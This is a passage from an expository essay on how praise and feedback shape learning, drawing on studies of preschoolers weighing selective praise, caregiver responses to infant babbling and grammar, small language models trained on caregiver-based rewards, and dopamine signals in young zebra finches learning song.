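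Ho and colleagues also designed the map so that sensible signals would produce a loop. Loops are harder to create in many everyday tasks, since a child who has brushed her teeth can't easily undo it and start again. Parents can also explain or demonstrate what they want, which the participants could not do.

It is unclear whether parents create positive reward cycles at home and whether children exploit them. Ho and colleagues think children and dogs can probably understand feedback as communication, because people taught the action-signalling learners so easily. But a child might also ignore a cycle because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to notice it, or because she has her own reasons to finish the task, such as needing the toilet. Comparing children of different ages could help separate these explanations. Children who treat praise as something to collect should get better at exploiting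 cycles as their foresight improves, while those who treat it as communication should keep finishing the task.

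## How young children judge praise

If praise is a message about what is good, as Ho and colleagues suggest, a child also has to decide how much to trust it. Her grandmother may call every drawing wonderful, while her teacher says so only about some. In *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018) tested whether four- and five-year-olds notice this difference and use it to judge their own work. The target value is the real quality of the work, which an adult's praise may not reflect.

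### Two teachers and two envelopes

Asaba and colleagues chose shape tracing because preschoolers know it and want to get better at it. An experimenter explained that the aim was to stay close to the lines. Each child traced two shapes, and the experimenter put each tracing away in an envelope for the rest of the session. The child then had to pick the better tracing in each of two other pairs, and the results included only children who got both right.

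Next, the child watched two videos in which a boy called Johnny asked a teacher which of his six tracings were good. Three followed the lines well and three clearly did not. The selective teacher said "Wow, that's great!" about the three good ones and "Hm, this one's okay!" about the others, in an equally friendly tone. The other teacher said all six were great.

The experimenter then took the child's own tracings out of the room in their envelopes. She returned and said that each teacher had looked at one tracing and called it great. The child had to choose the best one without opening the envelopes. The praise was the same for both, so only the teachers' past behaviour could guide the choice. Of 40 children, 29 (72.5%) chose the tracing that the selective teacher had praised. So did 87.2% of 86 adults, who chose between a child's tracings rather than their own.

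This was not because the children thought the selective teacher was nicer. When Asaba and colleagues asked a separate group of 40 children which teacher was trying to be nice, 82.5% pointed to the one who praised everything. Children of this age can apparently think someone is kind without trusting her judgement. However, the children who had just chosen an envelope showed no clear preference when asked the same question, possibly because their choice had influenced their answer.

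The children might also have followed a simpler rule, that praise is worth more from someone who rarely gives it. To test this, Asaba and colleagues replaced the teacher who praised everything with one who praised only the three bad tracings. Both teachers now praised three out of six, so the rule could not explain a preference for either. Of 24 four-year-olds, 18 (75%) chose the selective teacher's envelope, as did 90.1% of 91 adults. An earlier manuscript by Asaba and colleagues, with one fewer child, gives 73.9% for the children. The children must have noticed which tracings each teacher praised as well as how many.

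The sample is small, so the true share of four-year-olds who would choose this way could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 88%. Fewer than three-quarters of the children may have understood the task, because some could have chosen correctly by guessing. If half understood it and the other half guessed, about 75% would choose correctly.

### What a word of praise is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a child should learn from each teacher's praise. Suppose she starts out thinking that a hidden tracing is as likely to be good as bad. After hearing praise, the probability that it is good is

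P(good | praise) = P(praise | good)P(good) / [P(praise | good)P(good) + P(praise | bad)P(bad)]

The child has to estimate from the video how often the teacher praises good and bad work. The selective teacher praised all three good tracings and none of the three bad ones, but six examples are too few to conclude that she never makes mistakes. Add-one smoothing allows for this by adding one imaginary praised tracing and one imaginary unpraised tracing to each group. The teacher's estimated rate of praise is then (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8 for good work and (0 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.2 for bad work. Because she is four times as likely to praise good work as bad work, her praise raises the probability that the tracing is good from 0.5 to 0.8.

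| Teacher | Rate of praise for good work | Rate of praise for bad work | Probability of good work after "great" | Probability of good work after "okay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises only good work | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Praises everything | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Praises only bad work | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Praise from a teacher who praises everything does not change a child's opinion of the tracing. When a teacher prefers bad tracings to good ones, praise should lower the child's opinion and an "okay" should raise it.

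The experiments do not show whether children go that far. A child who ignored any teacher who had been wrong would have chosen the same envelopes. To test this, an experimenter could offer one tracing that the reversed teacher called okay and another that the indiscriminate teacher called great. According to the table, the "okay" tracing has a 0.8 chance of being good and the other only 0.5, so the child should choose the "okay" one. A child who merely distrusted both teachers would have no reason to prefer it.

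A teacher's praise is also more informative when she has a longer record of praising only good work. If she has praised all of n good tracings and none of n bad ones, she is n + 1 times as likely to praise good work as bad. After nine of each, one "great" from her would raise the probability that a new tracing is good from 0.5 to 0.91.

### When the child cannot check the work

This calculation assumes that the child knows which of Johnny's tracings were good. Asaba and colleagues made sure of this by using clear examples and testing the children first. At home, a child often has to judge her parents' praise without knowing how good her work is.

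Suppose the child misjudges two of Johnny's six tracings, mistaking a good one for bad and a bad one for good. She will then think the selective teacher praised two of three good tracings and one of three bad ones. With smoothing, the rates are 0.6 and 0.4, so this teacher's praise raises the chance that a tracing is good from 0.5 to only 0.6. A child can therefore tell whose praise to trust most easily in areas where she already has a fairly accurate internal reward model. Beginners, who need the praise more, are less able to check it.

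When children can't check what people say, they use other signs to decide whom to trust. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026) had 225 children aged four to eleven compare two speakers. One made statements that were always true but empty, such as "a dibleur is a dibleur", and the other made informative statements that the children couldn't verify, such as "a dibleur is a bird". Even four-year-olds preferred to learn from the informative speaker, unless her claims were clearly wrong, in which case they preferred the other speaker. A child might likewise trust detailed praise more than a bare "great", even when the detailed praise comes from a flatterer.

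Young children also treat niceness as a sign that someone is reliable. Asaba and colleagues cite studies in which preschoolers credited nice people with knowledge they could not have had, and even school-age children judged positive assessments of someone's work to be more accurate than negative ones. Marble, Boseovski and Hill (2021) warn that this preference may keep children from accepting useful criticism from an expert.

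The children in the tracing task also had two teachers to compare, which probably helped. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba showed children a puppet teacher who demonstrated one function of a toy that had four, and another who demonstrated the only function of a simpler toy. Six- and seven-year-olds rated the teacher who left functions out lower, whichever teacher they saw first. Four- and five-year-olds did so only if they had seen the fully informative teacher first. A young child whose whole family praises everything may likewise not notice that the praise leaves information out.

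Some children accept praise even when they know they have failed. In *Association Between Children's Theory of Mind and Responses to Insincere Praise* (Mizokawa, 2018), 72 Japanese children aged four to six heard two stories. In both, a puppet representing the child ran out of time while copying a pattern with blocks. In the first story, the teacher said nothing, and 52 children rated the work "not good". In the second, the teacher responded "great!" (*sugoi-ne!*), and 58% of those 52 rated the work good.

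The praise may not have caused all of this change. Mizokawa analysed only the children who had given the first failure the lower of two possible ratings, so their ratings could only stay the same or go up. In addition, the story with praise always came second. A group that heard two stories without praise would have shown how many children change their answer anyway.

Still, a child could reasonably change her mind here. If she thinks there is a 0.2 chance that her work is good, praise from someone she trusts as much as the selective teacher raises that chance to 0.5. The teacher in the story had no history of empty praise, so the children had little reason to doubt her. Children who scored higher on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and know, were less easily persuaded. Each extra point on a scale from 0 to 6 cut the odds of a "good" rating by more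 than half.

### Exaggerated praise

Adults adjust their praise to the child as well as to the work. In *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) asked 712 adults, mostly Dutch parents, to write down how they would praise six imaginary children. Praise counted as inflated if it contained a word such as "incredibly" or "perfect". The adults inflated 33% of their praise for children with low self-esteem and 18% for those with high self-esteem, a difference of just under half a standard deviation (d = 0.46).

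A second study found a similar pattern at home, where 114 parents gave their children 12 arithmetic problems. Children with lower self-esteem received more inflated praise (r = −0.23), even after controlling for the number of correct answers. The word "incredibly" therefore partly reflects how confident the adult thinks the child is. If low and high self-esteem are equally common, an inflated remark has a 65% chance of being meant for a child with low self-esteem, based on the rates in the first study.

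To test how praise affects children, Brummelman and colleagues had 240 science museum visitors aged eight to twelve copy a painting by Van Gogh. Each child then received a note in which a supposed professional painter called the drawing "incredibly beautiful", called it "beautiful", or did not comment on it. Next, the children chose what to draw from four pairs of figures, each pair with one easy and one difficult figure. The experimenters told them they would make more mistakes on the difficult figures but learn more.

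The effect of the praise depended on self-esteem, though this interaction was small (partial η² = 0.04, or about 4% of the variation the other factors did not explain). A child one standard deviation below average in self-esteem chose about 0.26 fewer difficult figures out of four than an average child after inflated praise, but about 0.29 more after plain praise. Brummelman and colleagues think inflated praise sets a standard that children with low self-esteem fear they won't meet.

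The children rated the inflated note as no less sincere than the plain one. They had seen only one of the painter's judgments, so they could not have known whether he called every drawing incredible. The experiment didn't measure how good the children thought their drawings were, so it doesn't show that inflated praise made their self-evaluation less accurate. Inflated praise might do so indirectly, since a child who keeps choosing easy figures gets no feedback on difficult ones.

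Later results are mixed. In *When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates* (2017), Brummelman and three colleagues followed 120 Dutch parents and their children, aged seven to eleven, and found that inflated praise predicted lower self-esteem. The study was observational, so something else about these families could explain the link.

*Parental praise and children's exploration* (Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij, 2022) is closer to a replication. In the experiment, 202 children aged eight to twelve copied a line in virtual reality 60 times without seeing what they drew. After each attempt, a green or red line showed whether they had succeeded. Halfway through, after an average of 18 failures, a parent said "You did well!", "You did *incredibly* well!" or nothing about the child's performance. The researchers then measured how much the children varied their movements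 after a failure, since trying different movements could help them find a better one.

In both experiments, children with lower self-esteem were more adventurous after plain praise than those with higher self-esteem. But inflated praise had no detectable effect in the second experiment, which used virtual reality, so the harm found in the first was not reproduced. Trying a different movement is also not the same as choosing a harder task. In a June 2026 update to *The delicate art of raising children’s self-esteem*, Brummelman wrote that newer research had strengthened the article's conclusions, and cited a 2023 meta-analysis of parents who accept their children only conditionally. The effect of conditional acceptance is a separate question from whether inflated praise does harm.

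### What praise reveals about expectations

Praise can also be a clue to what an adult expected. In *You're surprised at her success?*, Asaba, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that six-year-olds think a student is less competent if her success surprises the teacher. A delighted "you did it!" could therefore be accurate about the work and still lower a child's opinion of her ability.

It is less clear that children apply such reasoning to themselves. *Does teacher praise make children feel less smart?* describes two preregistered experiments in a virtual classroom, with 212 and 225 children aged seven to thirteen. The child and a virtual classmate did equally well, and the teacher praised one of them, both or neither. The researchers found no evidence that being the only one praised led children to conclude that the teacher thought they had needed to work harder. Zhu, Dweck and Gweon (2023)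 note that most research on how children seek information is about the outside world, and that studies of traits such as competence have often asked how children judge other people.

Older children also consider what the adult knows. Asaba, Santos, Jara-Ettinger and Leonard found that encouragement motivates adolescents most when it comes from someone who knows both their abilities and the subject. But praise from a better judge is not always better for the child. Asaba and colleagues note that praise for being clever can teach children that ability is fixed, and they suspect that such praise may do more harm when the teacher praises selectively.

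### From judging praise to feeling rewarded

Choosing an envelope shows which tracing a child thinks is better, but not whether she finds good tracing rewarding. Mizokawa's study suggests that children's judgments of work can differ from their feelings about it. On a scale from 0 to 3, children's positive feelings averaged 0.92 after failure without feedback and 2.33 after failure with praise. Children with a more mature theory of mind gave the praised work lower ratings, but they did not report feeling significantly less happy about the praise. If an internal reward model learns from how praise feels, a child might recognize that praise is empty and still come to value what she was praised for.

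Researchers have come closer to measuring internal reward by asking children what they deserve. According to BOLD's *Feedback helps kindergartners monitor their performance*, telling kindergartners whether their answers were right made them better at detecting errors and judging the rewards they had earned. Children with fewer cognitive resources had trouble combining the feedback with their memories of their answers.

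A more direct test would extend the tracing task. One teacher could praise a child's circles selectively while another praised all her triangles. The child would then keep tracing both shapes alone, knowing that nobody would look at the results. If discounting empty praise also protects her internal reward, she should be quicker to redo a badly traced circle than a badly traced triangle.

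## Caregiver responses and children's first language

Babies get feedback on their sounds long before they understand praise. When an eight-month-old babbles, her mother may smile, come closer or say something back. The target value here is speech that a competent speaker would accept, meaning well-formed syllables at first and grammatical sentences later. Learning to speak well is in the child's interest, but parents usually respond to what she wants or means, so their feedback is at best an indirect guide to how well she said it.

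### Babbling and well-timed responses

In 2003, the psychologists Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West published an experiment that separated the timing of feedback from its amount. The idea came from cowbirds. Female cowbirds do not sing, but they shape young males' songs with small, silent movements, as West, King and Goldstein (2003) describe in *Singing, socializing, and the music effect*.

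Thirty mothers and their babies, who were about eight months old, visited a playroom once to get used to it, then returned for three ten-minute periods. In the first period, they played as they would at home. In the second, half the mothers smiled, moved closer and touched the baby as soon as the baby made a sound, but did not speak. The other half did the same things when the experimenters told them to through headphones, whatever the baby was doing. Sturdy and Nicoladis (2017), in *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?*, call these mothers a yoked group, meaning their babies got a comparable amount of attention, but at times unrelated to their own sounds. In the last period, all the mothers played freely again.

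The babies whose mothers responded on time soon babbled more and better, with more syllables such as "da" and "gu" and a less nasal tone, according to *Babble Rousers*, a report in Science News. The other babies' babbling did not change, and the mothers did not know the purpose of the experiment, according to a column carried by KSL. Both groups received similar numbers of smiles and touches, so the difference must have come from the timing.

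It is less clear why the sounds got better as well as more frequent. According to the KSL column, the mothers responded to speechlike sounds, whereas Sturdy and Nicoladis and Science News describe them responding to the baby's sounds in general. If the mothers smiled only at speechlike sounds, simple reinforcement would explain the improvement. If they responded as much to a squeal as to a "da", reinforcement would explain only why the babies babbled more. Perhaps babies make their most mature sounds when they are engaged with somebody.

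The improvement lasted into the final ten minutes. But the mothers were still in the room and free to respond, so this does not show that the babies had come to find a good syllable rewarding in itself.

Timing also affects what babies learn from the words they hear. Goldstein and Schwade (2008), in *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning*, asked mothers of infants aged nine and a half months to respond with speech. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, some mothers used a long vowel and others used a word that alternated consonants and vowels. Infants who heard these responses right after their own babbling copied the general pattern rather than the particular sounds. They produced more full vowels if their mothers had used vowels, and more consonant–vowel syllables if their mothers had used words. Infants who heard the responses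 at other times did not pick up the pattern. A well-timed reply can therefore show a baby both that something worked and what to try next, while a reward signal can show only that something worked.

Babies will learn even from a machine if it responds promptly to their babbling. *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning*, published by The Sector, describes a Cornell University experiment in which more than 60 babies aged seven and eight months met either a stranger or a remote-controlled car. For some babies, the car rolled forward and played a vowel when they babbled, about as often as their own caregiver would have responded. For others, it did so on a schedule unrelated to their sounds. After ten minutes, the car or stranger stopped responding for two minutes. All the groups became more vocal, but the babies with the responsive car reacted most strongly, grabbing the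 car and babbling at it.

This reaction suggests that the babies were babbling at the car to make it respond, much as someone might tidy up to be praised later. Other evidence on this point is mixed. In *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, infants vocalised more and more over three minutes while an artificial agent imitated them, but there was no conclusive evidence that they tried to restart the imitation when it stopped.

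Goldstein, who also worked on the car study, suggests that babies may start out with little more than a "contingency detector", which draws their attention to whatever responds to them promptly. This would help a baby learn which responses are about her, but not whether they are deserved. The preschoolers in Asaba and colleagues' tracing task had begun to make that second judgment.

### Responses in everyday conversation

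Parents at home do not follow an experimenter's instructions, so Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi (2022), in *Communicative Feedback as a Mechanism Supporting the Production of Intelligible Speech*, looked at 367,774 exchanges between caregivers and 326 children aged 10 to 48 months. The exchanges came from CHILDES, a large archive of transcribed conversations. The researchers counted a caregiver as responding if she spoke within one second.

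Caregivers responded to speechlike sounds, including babbling, about 13 percentage points more often than to sounds such as crying and laughing. This gap is small, but a learner could use it. By the earlier calculation for noisy verdicts, a learner would need roughly 350 responses to have at most a 5% chance of misjudging one kind of sound, about 60 times as many as with perfect feedback. The transcripts average just over 200 exchanges each, so two would be enough. This assumes that each response is independent of the last and that the baby knows what response rate separates good sounds from bad.

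Caregivers also responded differently to clear and unclear speech. In Nikolaus and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of a response were a little over twice as high after a clear utterance as after an unclear one. The odds that a response was a clarification request, such as "what?" or "huh?", were about a third as high after a clear utterance.

The children's reactions were much weaker. A child's next sound was speechlike about one percentage point more often after a speechlike sound that got a response than after one that didn't. An earlier study by Warlaumont and colleagues, which used automatic sound recognition, found a difference of 3.6 points. Small effects could add up over several years. But nobody assigned the responses at random, so a lively conversation might produce both prompt replies and speechlike sounds without either causing the other.

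### The dispute over negative evidence

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner argued in the 1950s that children learn language through reinforcement. Noam Chomsky replied that parents were unlikely to be shaping children's speech as carefully as this would require, and that children learn regularities that are not apparent on the surface of the language, such as how English questions relate to statements.

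A child who says "goed" has applied a rule that works for most verbs. When she hears other people say "went", she learns that "went" is a word, but not that "goed" isn't one. Linguists use the term "negative evidence" for information that something is wrong. In 1970, Brown and Hanlon reported that parents rarely correct children's grammar. The parents they studied approved or disapproved of what children said mainly based on whether it was true. If children get no negative evidence, something else has to make them give up their mistakes, and many linguists concluded that it must be innate.

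Others replied that parents give hints without meaning to. A parent may ask "what?" or restate the child's sentence correctly, which is called a reformulation. *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors* (Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi, 2023) found such hints in a large collection of transcripts. Caregivers were more likely to say something like "okay" after a grammatical utterance and more likely to ask for clarification after an ungrammatical one. After negative feedback, the children's next utterances were more grammatical. This shows that children can repair a sentence when prompted, but not that they retain the correction.

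The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in 1993 that hints like these are too weak to matter. By his calculation, a child would have to repeat the same sentence more than 85 times to be reasonably sure it was ungrammatical. He also suspected that some hints were artefacts of how researchers classify replies. Almost everything parents say is grammatical, so a child's sentence that a parent repeats exactly is almost certainly grammatical, even if the parent paid no attention to its grammar.

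Neither point is conclusive. A child does not have to repeat one sentence 85 times if she can combine the evidence from all the sentences in which she makes the same mistake, though she has to know which sentences those are. And a hint that arises by accident can still be informative.

### Which part was wrong

Fourtassi's *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* gives the example of a child who says "Need some milk". The caregiver answers "Hm?" and the child tries again with "I need some milk". The child found the mistake, but "Hm?" applied to the whole utterance. The caregiver could also have said it because the child mumbled, used the wrong word for what she was pointing at, or spoke while the tap was running. Working out which part of one's behaviour caused a response is called the credit assignment problem.

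In principle, a child can work out which feature of a sentence prompts a response by averaging over many conversations. Suppose a mother says "Hm?" after 10% of complete sentences and 20% of sentences with no subject. If half of her daughter's sentences lack a subject, whether or not they mention milk, then sentences about milk get a "Hm?" 15% of the time, the same as her other sentences. The daughter can conclude that "milk" is not the problem. Sentences without a subject get a "Hm?" twice as often as complete ones, so she can learn that the missing subject matters.

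A child can learn from feedback which part of a sentence was wrong only if her sentences vary enough. If she drops the subject whenever she asks for milk and never otherwise, the word "milk" and the missing subject always occur together, and no amount of feedback can show her which one the caregiver is responding to. She also has to keep track of whether her sentences have subjects, which is one of many features she could track.

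### Reward models fitted to real caregivers

Children get many kinds of feedback at once, and withholding one kind for years to study its effect would be unethical. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, therefore gave different kinds of feedback to small language models. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can then produce sentences of its own.

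Liu and colleagues used very small versions of GPT-2, an early language model, as their learners. They first trained the models only on what caregivers in CHILDES had said to children, leaving out the children's own speech. Some models were trained on 100,000 words, others on 1 million or 10 million.

To build the feedback, Liu and colleagues scored the replies that followed children's utterances in CHILDES for each of four kinds of caregiver response. They then trained a separate network to predict this score from the child's utterance alone. Like Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's internal social reward model, the network estimates how a caregiver would react when no caregiver is there.

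Communicative feedback consists of clarification requests, which count against the utterance, and acknowledgments such as "okay" and "yeah", which count in its favour. Affective feedback is the warmth and approval in the reply, as measured by a program that recognises emotions in text. Semantic contingency is how close the reply's meaning is to what the child said.

Structural alignment is the degree to which the caregiver reuses the child's sentence pattern, even with different words. Liu and colleagues labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on, and listed the pairs of neighbouring labels in each utterance. The score is the number of distinct pairs the two utterances share, divided by the number of distinct pairs in the utterance that has more. If a child says "I want milk" and her mother answers "You want milk?", both utterances contain pronoun–verb and verb–noun, so the score is 1.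 If the child says "Want milk" and gets the same answer, they share only verb–noun, so the score is 0.5.

In the last step, each language model produced sentences from openings of one or two words, and Liu and colleagues trained it to produce sentences with higher predicted scores. They limited how far the models could drift from ordinary language, and gave a reward of −1 for sentences that were very short or did not end within 20 tokens (words or punctuation marks). They repeated the whole procedure with different random starting points.

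### Which responses improved the models' grammar

After this training, Liu and colleagues had the models produce up to 10,000 utterances per run and estimated how many were grammatical. They used a classifier from *Automatic Annotation of Grammaticality in Child-Caregiver Conversations* (Nikolaus, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), trained on human judgments of 20 transcripts of children aged two to five. The table gives the estimated change in the probability that an utterance was grammatical, compared with a model trained only by listening. The estimates adjust for sentence length and the number of non-words.

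| Feedback used as reward | After 1 million words of listening | After 10 million words of listening |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +0.077 | +0.060 |
| Clarification requests | +0.050 | +0.031 |
| Acknowledgments | +0.017 (not significant) | +0.017 (not significant) |
| Affective feedback | −0.038 | −0.031 |
| Semantic contingency | −0.092 | −0.061 |

After 1 million words of listening, a reward for structural alignment raised the share of grammatical utterances by about 8 percentage points, while a reward for semantic contingency lowered it by about 9. A second measure, based on grammar-correction software, showed largely the same pattern.

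Liu and colleagues think structural alignment works because caregivers, as competent speakers, tend to reuse a child's sentence pattern when it is well formed. Marcus dismissed something close to this as an artefact. His point still counts against the idea that parents are reacting to grammar, but a learner can benefit from the pattern whatever causes it.

The effects were mostly smaller in models trained on more language before the feedback began, which is the difference between the two columns. Liu and colleagues did not vary how many caregiver responses the reward models learned from, so their results show which kind of feedback helps, but not how much a learner needs or whether feedback becomes less useful as it accumulates. The models trained on only 100,000 words produced many non-words and gave erratic results, so a learner may need some language before feedback on whole sentences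 is useful.

### Why close and friendly replies can mislead

Training a model on a reward for caregiver replies that stay on the child's topic made its grammar worse. Liu and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a parent can reply more closely to a sentence she has understood. Their likely explanation is that parents also stay close to a child's meaning when they restate a faulty sentence. If a child says "He a lion" and her father answers "Yes, he's a lion", the two sentences mean almost the same thing, so the child's faulty sentence earns a high score. A model trained on this reward produced "He a lion" itself.

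If this is right, the feedback is biased rather than noisy, so more of it would not help. Structural alignment is less vulnerable to this problem because restating a faulty sentence changes its pattern. In the example about milk, the incomplete sentence scored half as high as the complete one, even though the mother gave the same answer to both.

Liu and colleagues have not tested the explanation. One test would be to remove the reformulations from the conversations, refit the reward model and see whether the harm disappears.

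A real child might still learn from her father's answer, since it contains the word she left out. Babies in Goldstein and Schwade's study learned patterns from timely speech in this way. The simulation keeps only a score from the reply and discards its words, so a helpful correction ends up rewarding the mistake. The poor result is therefore evidence against using semantic closeness as a reward, not against parents restating what their children say.

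Warm replies probably mislead for a different reason. The parents Brown and Hanlon studied reacted more to whether a sentence was true than to its grammar, and a parent may be just as delighted by "that my drawing" as by the correct version. Affective feedback also led the models to produce longer sentences, which leave more room for mistakes, although the estimates in the table already adjust for length. Liu and colleagues suggest that warmth may encourage children to vocalise more, which could help with pronunciation. Rewarding semantic contingency led the models to use more content words, such as nouns and verbs. Both kinds of feedback may therefore help with parts of language that a grammar score does not measure.

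### Better sentences but no better test scores

The gains appeared only in the sentences the models produced. Liu and colleagues also tested the models on BLiMP and Zorro, two standard sets of sentence pairs that differ in one detail, such as "The dogs in the park are jumping" and "The dog in the park are jumping". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. None of the rewards based on caregivers reliably improved the scores.

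An idealised reward that directly targeted grammatical errors did improve the models' test scores, and it made the sentences they produced more grammatical. But Liu and colleagues had trained the idealised reward model on the kind of sentence pairs that make up these tests. The result shows that this sort of training can improve a model's scores, but not that any caregiver could provide the necessary feedback.

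The tests may measure the wrong improvement. According to Fourtassi, at least 40% of the errors in children's ungrammatical utterances involve leaving out something obligatory, such as the subject of "Need some milk". The sentence pairs in the tests mostly cover other errors, so a model that had learned from caregivers not to drop subjects might score little higher.

The other possibility is that the models changed their policy without learning any new grammar. A speaker can make fewer mistakes by keeping to simple sentences, and Liu and colleagues' examples from the models trained on structural alignment include "he is a turtle" and "you are a good boy". A few examples cannot settle this, and Liu and colleagues point out that the models with the idealised reward had the least varied vocabulary but still made the clearest gains on the tests, so a narrower range of speech does not rule out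 real learning. They suggest building new tests around the mistakes that children and models actually make.

### Rewards for being understood

*Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* (Nikolaus and Fourtassi, 2026) introduced the method that Liu and colleagues later extended. The original version used only clarification requests as feedback. Its models also produced more grammatical utterances without doing better on the difficult grammar tests.

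*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) used communicative success as the reward. A speaker model had to convey a piece of information, and it earned a reward if a listener could use its message to answer a question. In a preliminary study, the listener did better with grammatical messages, so the reward carried some information about grammar. Yet training on the reward did not improve the speaker's grammar. When long messages carried a penalty, the speaker's messages became telegraphic, leaving out words the listener did not need.

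In *Wanting to be Understood*, Xu, Ralston and colleagues (2025) had a small model talk to Google's large language model Gemini, which played the parent. The small model had first been trained on about 725,000 words that parents had spoken to babies up to a year old. After each turn, Gemini rated how understandable the small model's last utterance was, from 0 to 100, and this rating was the reward. To avoid inflated scores, Xu and colleagues told Gemini to rate the utterances as a teacher observing the conversation. The small model's utterances became easier to understand and more like those of real children, but its grammar and its grasp of word meanings did not consistently improve. Understandability was also measured by Gemini's ratings, so that gain may partly reflect the kinds of utterances Gemini tends to rate highly.

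These results make sense if being understood and being grammatical are different targets. A listener can understand "Need some milk", so rewarding a child for being understood gives them little reason to add the "I". Real caregivers ask "Hm?" more often after ungrammatical sentences, which may be why Nikolaus and Fourtassi saw some improvement where Stöpler and colleagues did not. But the simulations also differ in many other ways, including their models and tasks. Liu and colleagues' comparison is better evidence because they changed only the reward. They found that the response most closely tied to the form of the sentence helped most.

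### Whether children use these signals

The simulations show that ordinary caregiver responses contain information about grammar that a learning program can use. They do not show that children use it, and the programs had several advantages over a child.

Liu and colleagues' reward models each started from DeBERTa, a network that had already learned a great deal about English from a large body of written text. Because DeBERTa already had some way of representing a missing subject, the reward models could learn that sentences without a subject tend to get certain replies. A two-year-old who is still working out what a sentence needs may not be able to connect her parents' replies to such errors as easily. Researchers could test how much this matters by training a reward model that starts with only the language a child has heard.

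The reward models also learned from many families and gave the language model a consistent prediction for each sentence, whereas a child gets one parent's actual reply, which may sometimes depend mostly on whether the parent is listening. But the models learned only from transcripts, while children can also use their parents' faces, gestures and tone of voice.

The evidence from children is mostly indirect. In a 2023 study cited by Liu and colleagues, Fusaroli and colleagues found that children did better on a later measure of grammatical knowledge if their caregivers had reused more of their sentence patterns. But parents may also find it easier to reuse the sentences of a child who already speaks well. No study described here tested whether children who had received more of a particular kind of response were better at noticing their own mistakes when nobody responded. Such a result would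 be evidence of an internal reward model for grammar, as distinct from a habit of speaking correctly.

Sturdy and Nicoladis argue that researchers should rule out reinforcement before proposing special mechanisms for learning language. They also point out that all typically developing children learn to talk in Western Samoa, where parents do not simplify their speech for young children, and in cultures where parents do not address children directly until the children start to speak. Any account based on caregiver feedback has to fit these facts. Such children might still get feedback once they begin speaking, since requests for clarification occur in many cultures. But children must be able to start talking without the smiles and touches that improved the babbling of American eight-month-olds within ten minutes.

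## How young zebra finches learn to judge their own song

A young male zebra finch listens to an adult male, often his father, and has usually memorised the song by the time he is 35 days old. He then practises for weeks until he can sing a close copy. He can do this alone, so he must have some way of judging his own attempts. In finches, unlike in babies, researchers can record brain activity that seems to reflect this judgement.

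### A model to match

The tutor's song gives a young finch a model to match. It is not caregiver feedback, because it contains no information about how well he has sung. Suppose a father never praises his daughter for tidying, but once shows her a tidy room. She can later compare the room with what she saw, even if it is in a state her father has never seen. A finch who remembers the song can likewise score any attempt at it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated learner built its internal reward model from thousands of scores. The finch can judge his song without being given scores, but he needs an accurate memory of the tutor's song and a way to measure how far a sound is from it.

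The target value here is closeness to the tutor's song. This is only a stand-in for how well the song will help the bird win a mate as an adult.

Between about 40 and 90 days of age, a young male zebra finch sings recognisable syllables, the separate sounds that make up his song, but they still vary a lot from one rendition to the next. The song settles into its adult form at around 90 days. By then he has practised it tens or even hundreds of thousands of times, according to Duke University School of Medicine's *How songbirds learn to sing, one brain connection at a time*.

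### Dopamine during practice

Experiments on adult finches had pointed to dopamine neurons in the midbrain as the place to look for the bird's judgement of its song. These neurons send fibres to Area X, a part of the basal ganglia that specialises in song. In 2016, Gadagkar and colleagues played distorting sounds over some renditions of a syllable while a bird was singing it. The neurons fired less after distorted renditions and more after undistorted ones. But the mistakes were artificial, and adults have already learned their song.

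Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, recorded dopamine responses to young birds' natural mistakes. They separated six males from their families at about 47 days, when the birds should already have memorised a song. They then gave each bird a sensor in Area X that glows more brightly as dopamine increases, and measured the glow through an optical fibre while he sang, from day 61 to day 100. Software described each rendition of a syllable with 124 acoustic measurements. The researchers defined a rendition's quality by how close it was to the bird's own adult version of the syllable, compared with his previous 11 renditions.

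Across the birds' 25 syllables, dopamine rose after the best tenth of renditions for 24 and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. Both changes came about a quarter of a second after the syllable began, and renditions of intermediate quality produced intermediate responses. Adjusting for loudness made no significant difference, so the dopamine changes did not simply reflect how forcefully the birds sang.

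Dopamine was higher when the current rendition was good and lower when recent ones had been good, which is how a prediction error behaves. Suppose a bird expects a quality of 6 out of 10 and sings a 7. The error is 1, so dopamine rises. If he expects a 9 two weeks later and sings the same 7, the error is −2, so dopamine falls.

Dopamine in Area X therefore reflects the difference between the quality of the current rendition, R, and what the bird expected. The reward signal itself is R, which some other part of the brain has to supply. Qi (2024), in *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning*, gives a reason to expect dopamine to follow this difference. If it followed absolute similarity to the tutor's song, a beginner would have almost none just when he had the most to learn.

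A father who praises only improvement produces a similar pattern, and a girl who stored his praise as a reward could come to prefer the bed to the boxes. The finch can avoid her mistake if he uses the error only to adjust his song. In the model that Kasdin and colleagues compared with their data, the bird adds a small random variation to each attempt. He then shifts his song towards that variation if the error is positive and away from it if the error is negative. COACH, the algorithm that uses human feedback to change a policy directly, works in much the same way. Unlike a COACH learner, the finch has his own source of R and can keep learning alone.

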